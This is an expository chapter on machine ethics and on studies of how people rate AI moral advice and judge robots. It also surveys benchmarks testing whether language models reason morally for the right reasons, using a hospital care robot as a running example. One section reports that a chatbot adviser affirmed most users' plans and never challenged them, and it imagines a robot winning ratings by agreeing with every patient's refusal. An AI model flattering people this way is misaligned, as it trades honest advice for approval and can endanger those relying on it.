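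Other researchers questioned the whole idea. Zeerak Talat and colleagues, in "On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language" (2022), criticised moving from describing what some people think to judging what is right. Delphi gives one verdict even where the people whose judgements it learned from may have disagreed, and it judges from a sentence or two, which leaves out most of what would matter in a real case. Kathleen Fraser and colleagues gave Delphi questions adapted from psychologists' morality questionnaires and found that, despite some inconsistencies, its answers tended to mirror the moral principles of the demographic groups that had labelled the data. For the care robot, this could mean that people in a distant country who have never worked on a ward had decided how much a refusal counts.

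Delphi's makers accepted much of this. Their later paper, "Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment" (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), describes Delphi as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of participants in the United States, which is a much narrower claim than that it knows right from wrong. The team reports that Delphi generalises better than language models without such training, but that it has limited awareness of other cultures and is susceptible to pervasive biases. They also tried a hybrid that combines Delphi's learned judgements with explicit top-down constraints, which they consider promising.

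So the project moved from examples towards principles, the opposite direction from the Andersons, who had begun with Bentham's principle. Both teams cite the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people should adjust their principles to fit their considered judgements about cases, and also revise those judgements to fit their principles. A purely bottom-up machine cannot make the second kind of revision. It can learn that people rank one race above another, but it has no principle that would give it a reason to reject the ranking.

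### What a prototype can show

A single working machine is enough to refute the claim that something is impossible. MedEthEx and GenEth show that a computer can learn a usable ethical rule from a few cases with agreed answers, and Winfield's robot shows that a machine can act on a prediction of harm to someone else. These results show feasibility only within the narrow settings where the machines worked.

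It's much harder to show that a prototype behaves well. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that more than half of the 48 machines had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a statement that the results looked reasonable. Of the rest, about half had been tested against some standard and about half came with a formal proof, which shows only that a machine meets its specification. The field had no agreed benchmarks and few data sets, and researchers rarely published their code, so others had difficulty checking a result or comparing two machines.

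The survey describes three sources for the right answers a test needs: ordinary people, experts in ethics, and the law. Ordinary people can share a prejudice, as Delphi's critics would point out; experts disagree with each other; and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, including most lies. The survey counts Winfield's robot among the machines tested against laws, but those laws seem to be Asimov's, which were designed to fail in his stories.

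Many prototypes also leave the hardest part of the job, interpreting the situation, to people. Only 27 per cent of the machines in the survey processed their input automatically. For the rest, someone first had to turn the situation into numbers or logical statements. MedEthEx depends on a health worker to judge whether a refusal is fully autonomous, and the experimenters told Winfield's robot where the hole was. A high score in such a test is weak evidence of how the same machine would perform if it had to work out the facts itself. Language models have since made it easier for machines to extract the facts from written descriptions.

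No prototype described here was compared with a nurse. GenEth's 28 questions measure agreement with ethicists, but nobody checked how often nurses would have agreed with them. GenEth's 88 per cent agreement would be a poor result if nurses agreed with the ethicists on 95 per cent of the questions, but an excellent one if they agreed on 70 per cent. The test is also far too small to reveal rare serious wrongs.

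Tolmeijer and colleagues recommend that experts in each field compile sets of typical cases with agreed answers. A hospital could then give the same cases to its nurses and its robot. Such a set would be much better than 28 questions, but it would leave out the refusals on which good nurses disagree, and the robot would have to handle those as soon as it started work.

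## How people judge the morals of machines

Psychologists have compared language models with people, though nobody compared MedEthEx or GenEth with a nurse. The psychologists usually show members of the public what a person and a model each wrote about a moral question and ask which is better. Other researchers describe something that a robot or a person did and ask how much blame the robot or person deserves. The first kind of study shows whether the public thinks machines write about morality as well as people do, and the second shows whether the public expects the same behaviour from machines and people.

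### GPT-4 against the undergraduates

In 2024 Aharoni and colleagues published what they believed was the first moral Turing test of a language model. They collected short explanations of why ten acts were or weren't wrong. Half the acts were moral wrongs, such as robbing a man at gunpoint to get money for drugs, and half only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The human explanations came from 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course, and the researchers kept the best one for each act. For the machine's explanations, they used the first that OpenAI's GPT-4 produced, within a length limit.

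Of the 299 US adults who completed the survey, 286 passed its attention checks and were included in the analysis. For each pair of explanations, they said which writer showed more of each of ten qualities, such as virtue and trustworthiness, or that they had no preference. Nobody had told them that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed.

Each participant's score is the number of pairs in which they preferred GPT-4 minus the number in which they preferred the student, so it can range from −10 to 10. The median participant favoured GPT-4 by 3 on intelligence, by 2 on rationality, and by 1 on virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. There was no reliable difference in compassion or bias. The effect on overall quality was large (r = 0.64) because r measures how consistently people leaned towards GPT-4, but the median lean was only 1.4 pairs out of 10. GPT-4 still passed the comparative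 moral Turing test, which requires only that judges don't find the machine less moral than the human.

The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked them to identify it. The median participant got seven out of ten right, so GPT-4 failed the original test, in which judges must do no better than chance. Accuracy ranged from 58 per cent for a case of arson to 82 per cent for one of trying on a shirt in a shop.

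When asked how the explanations differed, 70 per cent of participants mentioned word choice and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's explanations averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. About two-thirds of participants commented at least once on how rational or emotional an explanation was, mostly describing the computer's as more rational and less emotional. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the higher quality of GPT-4's explanations may itself have been a clue to their source. Their data can't confirm this, because the better explanations were also longer and more formal, and participants gave their reasons only after learning that a computer had taken part.

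The same problem affects the ratings. In the robbery case, the student and GPT-4 both said the robber was wrong. The student wrote that the robber had robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 mentioned the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and a cycle of addiction and harm. Since the verdict was the same, people who preferred GPT-4's explanation may have been responding to its vocabulary. A published reply makes this objection in its title, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025).

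### GPT-4 against The Ethicist

A professional is harder for a model to outperform than a first-year student. Two research teams have compared a model's answers with those of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times column The Ethicist.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of the ethicist Kwame Anthony Appiah. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and that the two clearly differed on every quality except nuance. In an earlier part of the project, raters also slightly preferred a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements to those of ordinary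 people.

The other team, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) at the Wharton business school, noticed that some of these columns might have been in GPT-4o's training data. For *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, they therefore chose 20 dilemmas published after the model they used, GPT-4, was released. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that a difference in style wouldn't decide the result.

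The pilot study had 187 participants, including a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Some participants rated single pieces of advice without knowing the source, and they rated GPT-4's and Appiah's almost equally (d = 0.08, where d is the difference in standard deviations and 0.2 is usually considered small). Others chose between the two, and they chose GPT-4's advice 57 per cent of the time. People recruited online chose it 59.6 per cent of the time, the experts 55.5 per cent and business students 51.3 per cent, but only the online group differed reliably from an even split. Just 11 experts made these choices, too few to show that ethicists in general prefer the machine's advice or even consider it equal.

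The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Getting advice from a human expert or from an AI | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with sources named | Which advice was more useful | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, without sources | Which advice was more useful | 53.7% |

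Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become less averse to an AI's ethical advice once they see how good it is. They acknowledge that the difference between the first two rows doesn't establish this, because the question changed too. Someone might want to consult a human and still think a particular answer from an AI was more useful. The last two rows are a fair comparison. The same advice lost about seven percentage points when people knew a machine had written it.

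In four of the dilemmas, participants chose the AI less often after reading its advice. These were mostly less emotional questions, such as whether someone may move unattended beach gear. Appiah had said clearly what to do, while the AI's advice was more abstract. A nurse who asks the care robot what to do about a refusal will probably want a clear answer too.

Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports that Appiah attributed the overall result to the model's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found in its training data. If he is right, a machine scores well on these tests by saying what most people already believe. Such advice is often good, but judges in a slave-owning society would have rated an abolitionist's advice poorly.

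### When people think a machine wrote it

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tested whether people agree less with a moral judgement when they think it came from a machine. The team, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two OpenAI GPT-3.5 models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Some scenarios had no moral content, some were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley, and some were personal ones, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. The 230 participants read the answers, guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They earned five cents for each correct guess.

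Participants correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written an answer 64 per cent of the time with davinci-002 and 71 per cent with davinci-003, the more advanced model. They agreed more with the human answers in the scenarios without moral content (d = 0.58) and more with the machthe machines' answers in the personal dilemmas (d = 0.49). But in every kind of scenario they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, regardless of who had written them (d between 0.31 and 0.67).

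Garcia and colleagues think this may be a bias in favour of one's own group, humans. The causation could also run the other way, if participants who disliked an answer concluded that a machine had written it. The researchers measured participants' beliefs about the source but didn't control them. Meincke and colleagues showed the sources to one group and hid them from another, so their experiment is better evidence that the label itself matters, though the effect they found was modest.

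In a further test, Garcia's team had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to be shorter and contain typing errors, like the human ones. Participants then identified the source less than 60 per cent of the time, and no longer preferred the machine's answers in the personal dilemmas. This is only weak evidence that careful writing had produced the preference, because davinci-002's original answers already had no statistically clear advantage, and neither length nor typing errors predicted whether people agreed with an answer.

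The wording of the reasons mattered more. Participants tended to disagree with answers containing words often used to weigh costs and benefits, such as "lives", "save" and "deaths", and to agree with answers containing the word "murder". The models were no more utilitarian than the people who had answered the same questions, contrary to a common belief about machines.

All these tests used old models. The GPT-3.5 models came out in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and today's models write much better. Newer models would probably do at least as well in blind ratings, but it would still be unclear whether people were rating the morals or the writing.

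### Better ratings, same donations

Most of these tests use a single written answer, whereas people usually consult a chatbot in conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment involving a real decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed it by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided alone. The analysis covers 572 people, including the human advisers.

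People advised by the chatbot rated their adviser as more rational (d = 0.98) and more trustworthy (d = 0.92) than people advised by a human did. These differences are large, but the human advisers were ordinary participants with no training, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the chatbot's 525. More than a third of the people they advised didn't believe their adviser was human.

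People donated an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 after talking to nobody, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With samples of this size, the results are still compatible with the chatbot lowering donations by about £10 compared with no advice. The safest conclusion is that a large advantage in ratings didn't greatly change how people behaved.

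One reason may be that the chatbot tended to agree with people. By one measure, 87 per cent of the chatbot advisers affirmed what the person was doing or planning, compared with 47 per cent of the human advisers, and the chatbot never openly challenged anyone. People also rated both kinds of adviser as less manipulative when the advice matched their own first opinion. A care robot could likewise get high ratings from patients by agreeing with every refusal, including one from a feverish patient too confused to decide.

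The experiment also gives a reason to distrust single-question tests. When the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, it allocated the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it suggested an amount at all, the average was £36.70, close to the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. The model's answer in isolation therefore didn't predict the advice it would give to a real person, and giving advice is still different from acting. None of these studies compares what a machine and a person did when somebody's welfare depended on it, which is what Allen, Varner and Zinser had in mind when they proposed judging actions.

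### Following advice without trusting it

People's ratings of a machine's moral competence would be better evidence if people could tell good moral reasons from bad ones. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this in three studies of everyday dilemmas between selfish and unselfish acts. In the first, everyone read advice written by a language model, but some were told it came from a human philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, yet the advice changed their minds equally in both cases. In the second, participants first saw the model give either sensible or irrelevant advice, which made no difference to how much they followed its later advice. In the third, a recommendation with good reasons persuaded people no more than the same recommendation with no reasons, though absurd reasons did seem to put them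 off.

*Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 participants, found that people accepted a chatbot's advice as readily without reasons as with them, and that the same was true of advice they thought came from a human. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, found across 18 moral dilemmas that an AI's recommendations influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did when the AI gave its reasoning, and less when it didn't. It isn't clear why the results differ.

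*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) surveyed 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice. In Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl's *Zombies in the Loop?* (2022), people relied on an algorithm's ethical advice even after learning of reasons to distrust it.

A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that nurses who say they distrust the robot will catch its mistakes. These studies also weaken the case for using a panel of ordinary people as examiners. A panel would probably notice a ridiculous justification, but might not distinguish a good reason from one that only sounds plausible. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports a study in which people's trust in an AI's moral recommendations depended on how well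 its tone suited the seriousness of the situation. A kind tone has some value to a patient, but a robot with that tone could still give up too soon on persuading her to take her heart tablets.

### Different rules for robots

People might judge a machine differently from a good nurse even if it behaved exactly as the nurse does, because they don't always want robots and humans to do the same thing. The philosophers Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff (2025) call such a difference a value fork.

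The best-known example is "Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?" (2015), by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which describes two experiments with 316 participants. A runaway train in a mine is about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a repair robot can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing.

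*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports further evidence of this asymmetry from three studies that also varied the robot's appearance. The more human a robot looked, the more people judged it as they would judge a human. The asymmetry is therefore a doubtful guide to what a robot ought to do, since a manufacturer could change the standard by making the same machine look more human.

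People agree only in some cases with Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who argued that a robot should do whatever has the best results. *Innocence over utilitarianism* describes eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, about a rescue in which the robot couldn't stand aside. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent victim of an accident than of one that saved the two people who had caused it. They preferred the robot to save the greater number only when all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame.

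*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, by Myers and Everett, reports four studies with 2,604 participants. Participants expected AI advisers to favour the greater good, but they had less trust in advisers who gave utilitarian advice, whether the adviser was a human or a machine.

"Moral psychology of nursing robots" (2023), by the psychologist Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, reports the experiments most relevant to the care robot. In them, a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Across four experiments with 2,150 participants, people preferred a nurse who respected the patient's wishes, whether the nurse was a human or a robot. When the nurse did use force, they objected more if it was a robot. It made no difference whether the patient then lived or died. Most people seem to want the robot to give the patient's refusal at least as much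 weight as a human nurse would. A designer who relied only on the runaway-train results, and built the robot to do whatever saves the most lives, would badly misjudge what people want.

### Whether people blame machines more

Allen, Varner and Zinser predicted that people would tolerate less from machines than from humans. Experiments have supported this prediction in some situations and contradicted it in others. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes how Yuyan Zhang and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting results of earlier studies. In three experiments with 626 participants, people judged an AI more harshly than a human in the trolley dilemma, whether or not it diverted the trolley. In the footbridge dilemma, their judgments depended on whether the agent pushed the man, not on whether the agent was a human or an AI.

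In 2025 Laakasuo's group reported eight experiments on end-of-life care, with 5,837 participants. People approved less of an AI doctor's decision to withdraw life support than of the same decision by a human doctor. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support or ended the patient's life at the patient's own request. It was partly due to a belief that the AI was less competent, so a good enough track record might remove some of the extra disapproval.

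People judge discrimination less harshly when a machine does it. In eight studies, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues described companies whose hiring process discriminated against women. When an algorithm had made the decisions instead of a person, participants were less outraged, because they thought the algorithm was less likely to be prejudiced. They also held the company less responsible.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to judge car crashes in which a human and a computer shared control and a pedestrian died. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

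| Case | Whom people judge more harshly |
|---|---|
| Letting four miners die when diverting the train would kill only one | The robot |
| Forcing medicine on an unwilling patient | The robot |
| Withdrawing life support | The AI doctor |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge to save others | Neither |
| Rejecting job applicants because they are women | The human |
| A fatal crash after mistakes by both the driver and the car | The human |

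The public doesn't always hold machines to a higher standard, and some of the differences are hard to defend. A woman who loses a job because of a biased algorithm is no better off for its lack of contempt. A company can also find and fix bias in its software more easily than in its managers, which is a reason to be stricter with the company when the bias is in its software.

Many people would rather machines didn't make moral decisions at all. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies from 2018 on decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked leaving these decisions to machines even when the results were good, partly because they thought machines can't fully think or feel. No performance standard would satisfy someone who objects for that reason, because the objection isn't about how often the machine goes wrong.

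### How safe a car must be

The most direct attempts to measure how well people expect machines to behave have been studies of driverless cars. For "How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?" (2019), Peng Liu and colleagues surveyed 499 people. Each person judged whether a given level of road risk was acceptable, either for human-driven cars or for self-driving ones. From the answers, the researchers estimated that a self-driving car would have to be four to five times as safe as a human driver for people to find it equally tolerable. About half of the respondents hoped that it would be roughly a hundred times as safe as present traffic.

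In a 2021 paper reporting three studies with 4,566 participants, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan suggested two reasons why people object to self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than the average human driver. People have a general aversion to algorithms, and most think they drive better than average. A driver who believes this will expect such a car to be less safe than her own driving. She may be right if she really is a good driver, but some of the drivers who think so must be wrong, and the bad ones would gain most from switching.

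A very strict safety standard can lead to more deaths. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND modelled the effect of allowing self-driving cars on the roads at different levels of safety. In most of the futures they considered, allowing the cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They assumed that the cars would keep improving, but could not predict whether an early run of deaths would turn the public against the technology. That risk is the best practical argument for waiting longer.

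If the care robot had to perform four or five times better than the nurse, who acts wrongly in 10 cases out of 100, it could act wrongly in at most two. The robot that acts wrongly in three would fail this standard, and patients would continue to suffer the nurse's ten wrongs. The arguments for a stricter standard concern particular kinds of fault, such as those the makers could remove, so they don't support applying the same multiplier to every error.

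### Can public opinion set the standard?

The largest survey of what people want from machines is the Moral Machine, a website that Awad and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2018. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in factors such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

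Visitors most strongly preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though criminals ranked below dogs overall. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and people in countries with greater economic inequality gave more weight to social status.

Programming cars with these results would be a mistake. The visitors weren't a representative sample, since most were young men who had chosen to play, and the website forced them to choose between the two groups. Bigman and Gray replied in 2020 that most people prefer cars to ignore characteristics such as sex, age and status when they are given that option. A German government commission had already decided in 2017 that cars must not choose between victims on the basis of personal features. On age, this contradicts one of the strongest preferences on the website, though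 the same visitors might have agreed with the commission if they could have said that age shouldn't matter.

People may also want one rule for everyone else and another for themselves. In surveys that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published in 2016, participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. They hoped other people would buy these cars, but preferred a car that would protect its passengers when choosing for themselves. A government asking citizens which cars should be legal would therefore get a different answer from a company asking customers which car they wanted.

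Public opinion still matters. The people who live with a machine's mistakes have a strong claim to be heard, and on some subjects they are the best source. If most patients find force from a robot worse than force from a nurse, it probably frightens or humiliates them more, and the hospital should count that as a harm even if the medical result is the same. Surveys can also reveal a consideration that engineers overlooked, as the nursing experiments would for an engineer who expected people to want a utilitarian robot.

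Surveys are much less useful for deciding how many mistakes to allow. Respondents usually judge a scenario a few lines long, with certain facts and a known outcome, and their answers can depend on the robot's face or the options offered. They also rarely know how well humans do the job now. A hospital could ask residents whether they would rather sleep than be woken for a vitamin pill, and it should take their answer seriously. But before asking how many refusals the robot may misjudge, it should find out how many the night nurse misjudges and tell them.

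## Do language models judge for the right reasons?

A care robot that runs on a language model might accept all the right refusals in a hospital's test because the patients understood what they were refusing, or only because they were calm and polite. The results would be the same either way. On the ward, though, a robot that had learned to respond to politeness would argue with a clear-headed patient who swore at it and leave a patient confused by fever alone if she said "no, thank you".

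People who rate a model's moral advice see only what it wrote, so their ratings can't settle whether it judged for the right reasons. Researchers have begun to look for tests that can.

### Performance and competence

Julia Haas and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, set out the problem in *Nature* in February 2026. They distinguish moral performance from moral competence, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site run by one co-author's university. A model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, whatever produces them. It is competent if it produces those outputs because of the considerations that make them appropriate.

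Competence in this sense doesn't require consciousness or make a machine open to blame, so it is less than most philosophers require of a moral agent. A hospital has a practical reason to want it, because no test can cover every refusal that might occur, and a robot that responds to the right facts in the test will probably respond to them elsewhere. Haas and colleagues think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will behave reliably when many people use it.

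Haas and colleagues describe three difficulties in testing whether language models judge for the right reasons. One is that a model may only imitate moral reasoning. Language models have read most of the published dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them, so they may answer a familiar case well mostly from memory. Haas and colleagues want new questions that a model can't answer by guessing what people expect to hear. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and an unusual family tree. For the care robot, an examiner might describe a patient who refuses a tablet because it came out of another patient's box. A competent model would point out that she is right to refuse it, while one that had only learned how discussions of refused medicine usually go might produce a thoughtful paragraph about autonomy and health.

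Moral considerations also interact. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but usually fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, and the day of the week doesn't matter in either case. Haas and colleagues propose varying a scenario's morally relevant and irrelevant details, its wording, and the format of the question. The robot's answer should change if the patient is refusing a heart tablet instead of a vitamin pill, but not if her name is Joan instead of Jean. A good test needs both relevant and irrelevant changes, because a model that always advised respecting the patient's wishes would correctly ignore irrelevant details but would also let the feverish patient die.

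The last difficulty is that moral views differ across cultures. In some places a family expects a doctor to tell them bad news before telling the patient, which would be a scandal elsewhere. Better-written questions can't solve this problem, and Haas and colleagues suggest a worldwide effort to develop separate tests for different cultures. Such tests could show whether a robot knows the local norms, but someone would still have to decide which of those norms it should follow.

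Joshua May, a co-author, doesn't believe that current AI systems have moral competence. The paper's argument supports the weaker conclusion that nobody yet has the tests to find out.

### Marking the reasoning

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of language models from 2020 to 2025 and found that all but one asked the models for moral verdicts. Three-quarters compared the verdicts with a reference answer, such as a crowd's or an expert's. This is a poor test of competence, because a model can reach the accepted answer for a bad reason, and reasonable people often disagree about which answer is right.

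Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *MoReBench*, marked the reasoning instead. They collected 1,000 dilemmas in which either a person wants advice or an AI has to act on its own. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, most with doctorates, wrote a marking rubric for each dilemma. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, at least 20 per dilemma, each weighted from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful).

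A very short rubric for a case in which a patient refuses her heart tablet might give 3 points for asking whether she is of sound mind, 2 for explaining the danger of missing the dose and 1 for considering her family. It might also have a criterion of −3 for advising the nurse to hide the tablet in food. An answer earns those 3 points by not giving that advice, so the maximum is 9. An answer that earned everything except the 2 points for explaining the danger would score 7 out of 9, or 78 per cent.

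Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, on 500 of the dilemmas. They used another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to grade each model's thinking trace, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer. They had first compared GPT-OSS-120B's grades with those of human experts.

| What the criteria check | Average share satisfied | Lowest model | Highest model |
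|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% | 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% | 71.0% |
| Explaining how the considerations bear on each other | 47.9% | 26.9% | 65.1% |
| Helping to resolve the dilemma | 50.1% | 27.0% | 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% | 72.0% | 85.5% |

The models were good at avoiding harmful advice and much worse at everything else. Claude Opus 4.1's reasoning, for example, tended to include a promise of balanced analysis but no recommendation about what anyone should do. Models' scores were almost unrelated to their results on well-known tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

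Some of the differences probably reflect how much of their reasoning the models show. Companies usually release only a summary of a closed model's reasoning, which leaves things out. The full reasoning is available for the three models that identified the most considerations, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen3. Small models often scored higher than large ones from the same company, and Chiu and colleagues suspect this is because the small ones wrote out more of their steps.

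A score of 50 per cent is also hard to interpret. To check that the rubrics didn't favour one side of a dilemma, Chiu and colleagues had expert philosophers write two sets of high-quality reasoning, in pieces of about 500 words, arguing for different conclusions on 30 of the cases. The sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, apparently out of 1, while the average model satisfied about 53 per cent of the criteria. The comparison is rough, since the experts' pieces and the models' working differ in length and cover different numbers of cases, but it gives little reason to think that the models reasoned worse than the experts.

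### When models write the rubrics

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (June 2026), Zhu and Lazar argue that MoReBench gave philosophers and models different tasks. The philosophers listed what a good analysis should contain, while the models wrote an analysis, and no sensible analysis contains everything on such a list. They therefore had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, and used the same marker to check how much of each human rubric the models' rubrics covered.

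| Model | Share of the human rubric that its rubric covered | Score of its ordinary analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The first two models date from early 2026 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025. The other four are small models from 2023 and 2024. Gemini's 71.9 per cent also supports the suspicion about summaries, since the model was among the worst when Chiu and colleagues graded its reasoning.

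Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the human criteria broke MoReBench's own rules. Each criterion was supposed to describe something that most good answers would include, without depending on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark and proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together they rewrote 44 per cent of the criteria. Some of the originals had demanded two things at once, such as a solution that was both suitable and humane. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 per cent.

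This is good evidence that the low scores didn't come from ignorance of what matters morally. It is much weaker evidence that the models reason well, because LLaMA 3.1 8B covered more of the human rubrics than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, even though its own analyses were far worse. Either this kind of moral knowledge is very easy for a model to pick up, or writing a long list of considerations is too easy a test. The rewritten benchmark also hardly separates weak models from strong ones. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 per cent on it, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2.

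Having models correct the philosophers' work also carries some risk. Zhu and Lazar chose GPT-5.4 because it was the strictest of three models they tried, and all three ranked the human rubrics last. But the models may share a preference for criteria that sound like their own writing. A criterion can also be specific for a good reason. "Considers the patient's condition" is more general than "asks whether the fever has confused her", and a model could satisfy the general version without checking for confusion, even though that check could save her life.

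The two papers are more compatible than they look. Models can identify most of the considerations that philosophers think important, but leave out many of them when writing an analysis. Some of those omissions are harmless, because a good analysis has to be selective, but others may not be. A student nurse who could list every reason to check on a confused patient, but usually forgot half of them at the bedside, would fail the placement despite passing the written exam. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

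### Finding the facts that matter

Whoever writes a dilemma has already made part of the moral judgment by choosing which details to mention. A real patient's refusal comes mixed up with the weather, the noise of the television and a long story about her grandson. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much models depend on this selection. They used six models released in 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.

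In the first experiment, models and members of the public analysed 12 published scenarios, and 590 people then compared the answers in pairs. They judged which answer was better at identifying the relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons for them, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what further information would help. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of these, although the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario. The models' advantages were small. The largest was GPT-4o's at identifying relevant features, where people would be expected to prefer its answer about 58 per cent of the time.

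For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded words and with plenty of irrelevant detail. Several models were now significantly worse than humans at identifying what mattered. The models had not seen these scenarios before but may have seen the published ones in training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the irrelevant detail.

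Newer models seem to do much better. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a follow-up in which researchers tested eight models on 1,000 cases, adding irrelevant details, emotional distractions or an unrelated chat. These additions often changed how many features a model listed but left the moral content mostly unchanged. Seth Lazar, a philosopher who worked on both studies, writes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that models are now better than people, including philosophers, at identifying the relevant features of a written case.

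Steadiness alone doesn't show that a model picks out what matters. As the follow-up points out, a model that produced the same generic list for every case would be perfectly steady but completely insensitive to the details. The list "autonomy, health, family, trust" would fit any refusal on the ward. Lazar mentions that the added noise badly disrupted one very small model's answers, so the test can detect at least some failures. But it uses written cases, and a care robot would have to work from cameras and microphones. Lazar's group has also labelled 190 video clips to test what models pick out in them, but has not yet drawn firm conclusions.

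Knowing what to ask may matter even more than noticing the details already given. If a patient refuses her tablet, the most useful response might be to find out whether she has already taken one. Of the 69 evaluations that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

### When irrelevant details change the verdict

A model might identify all the right considerations and still choose between them on irrelevant grounds. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the moral preferences of language models could not be accepted.

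Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested moods instead of labels. Before each moral question, they gave the model a short story or picture that was pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (a morning routine) or unpleasant (a foul smell). They tested the stories on four models: Llama 3.2 3B (2024), Gemma 3 4B (2025), Qwen3 4B (2025) and GPT-4.1 (2025). In dilemmas where both options broke some moral rule, the stories shifted the probability of choosing an option by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model.

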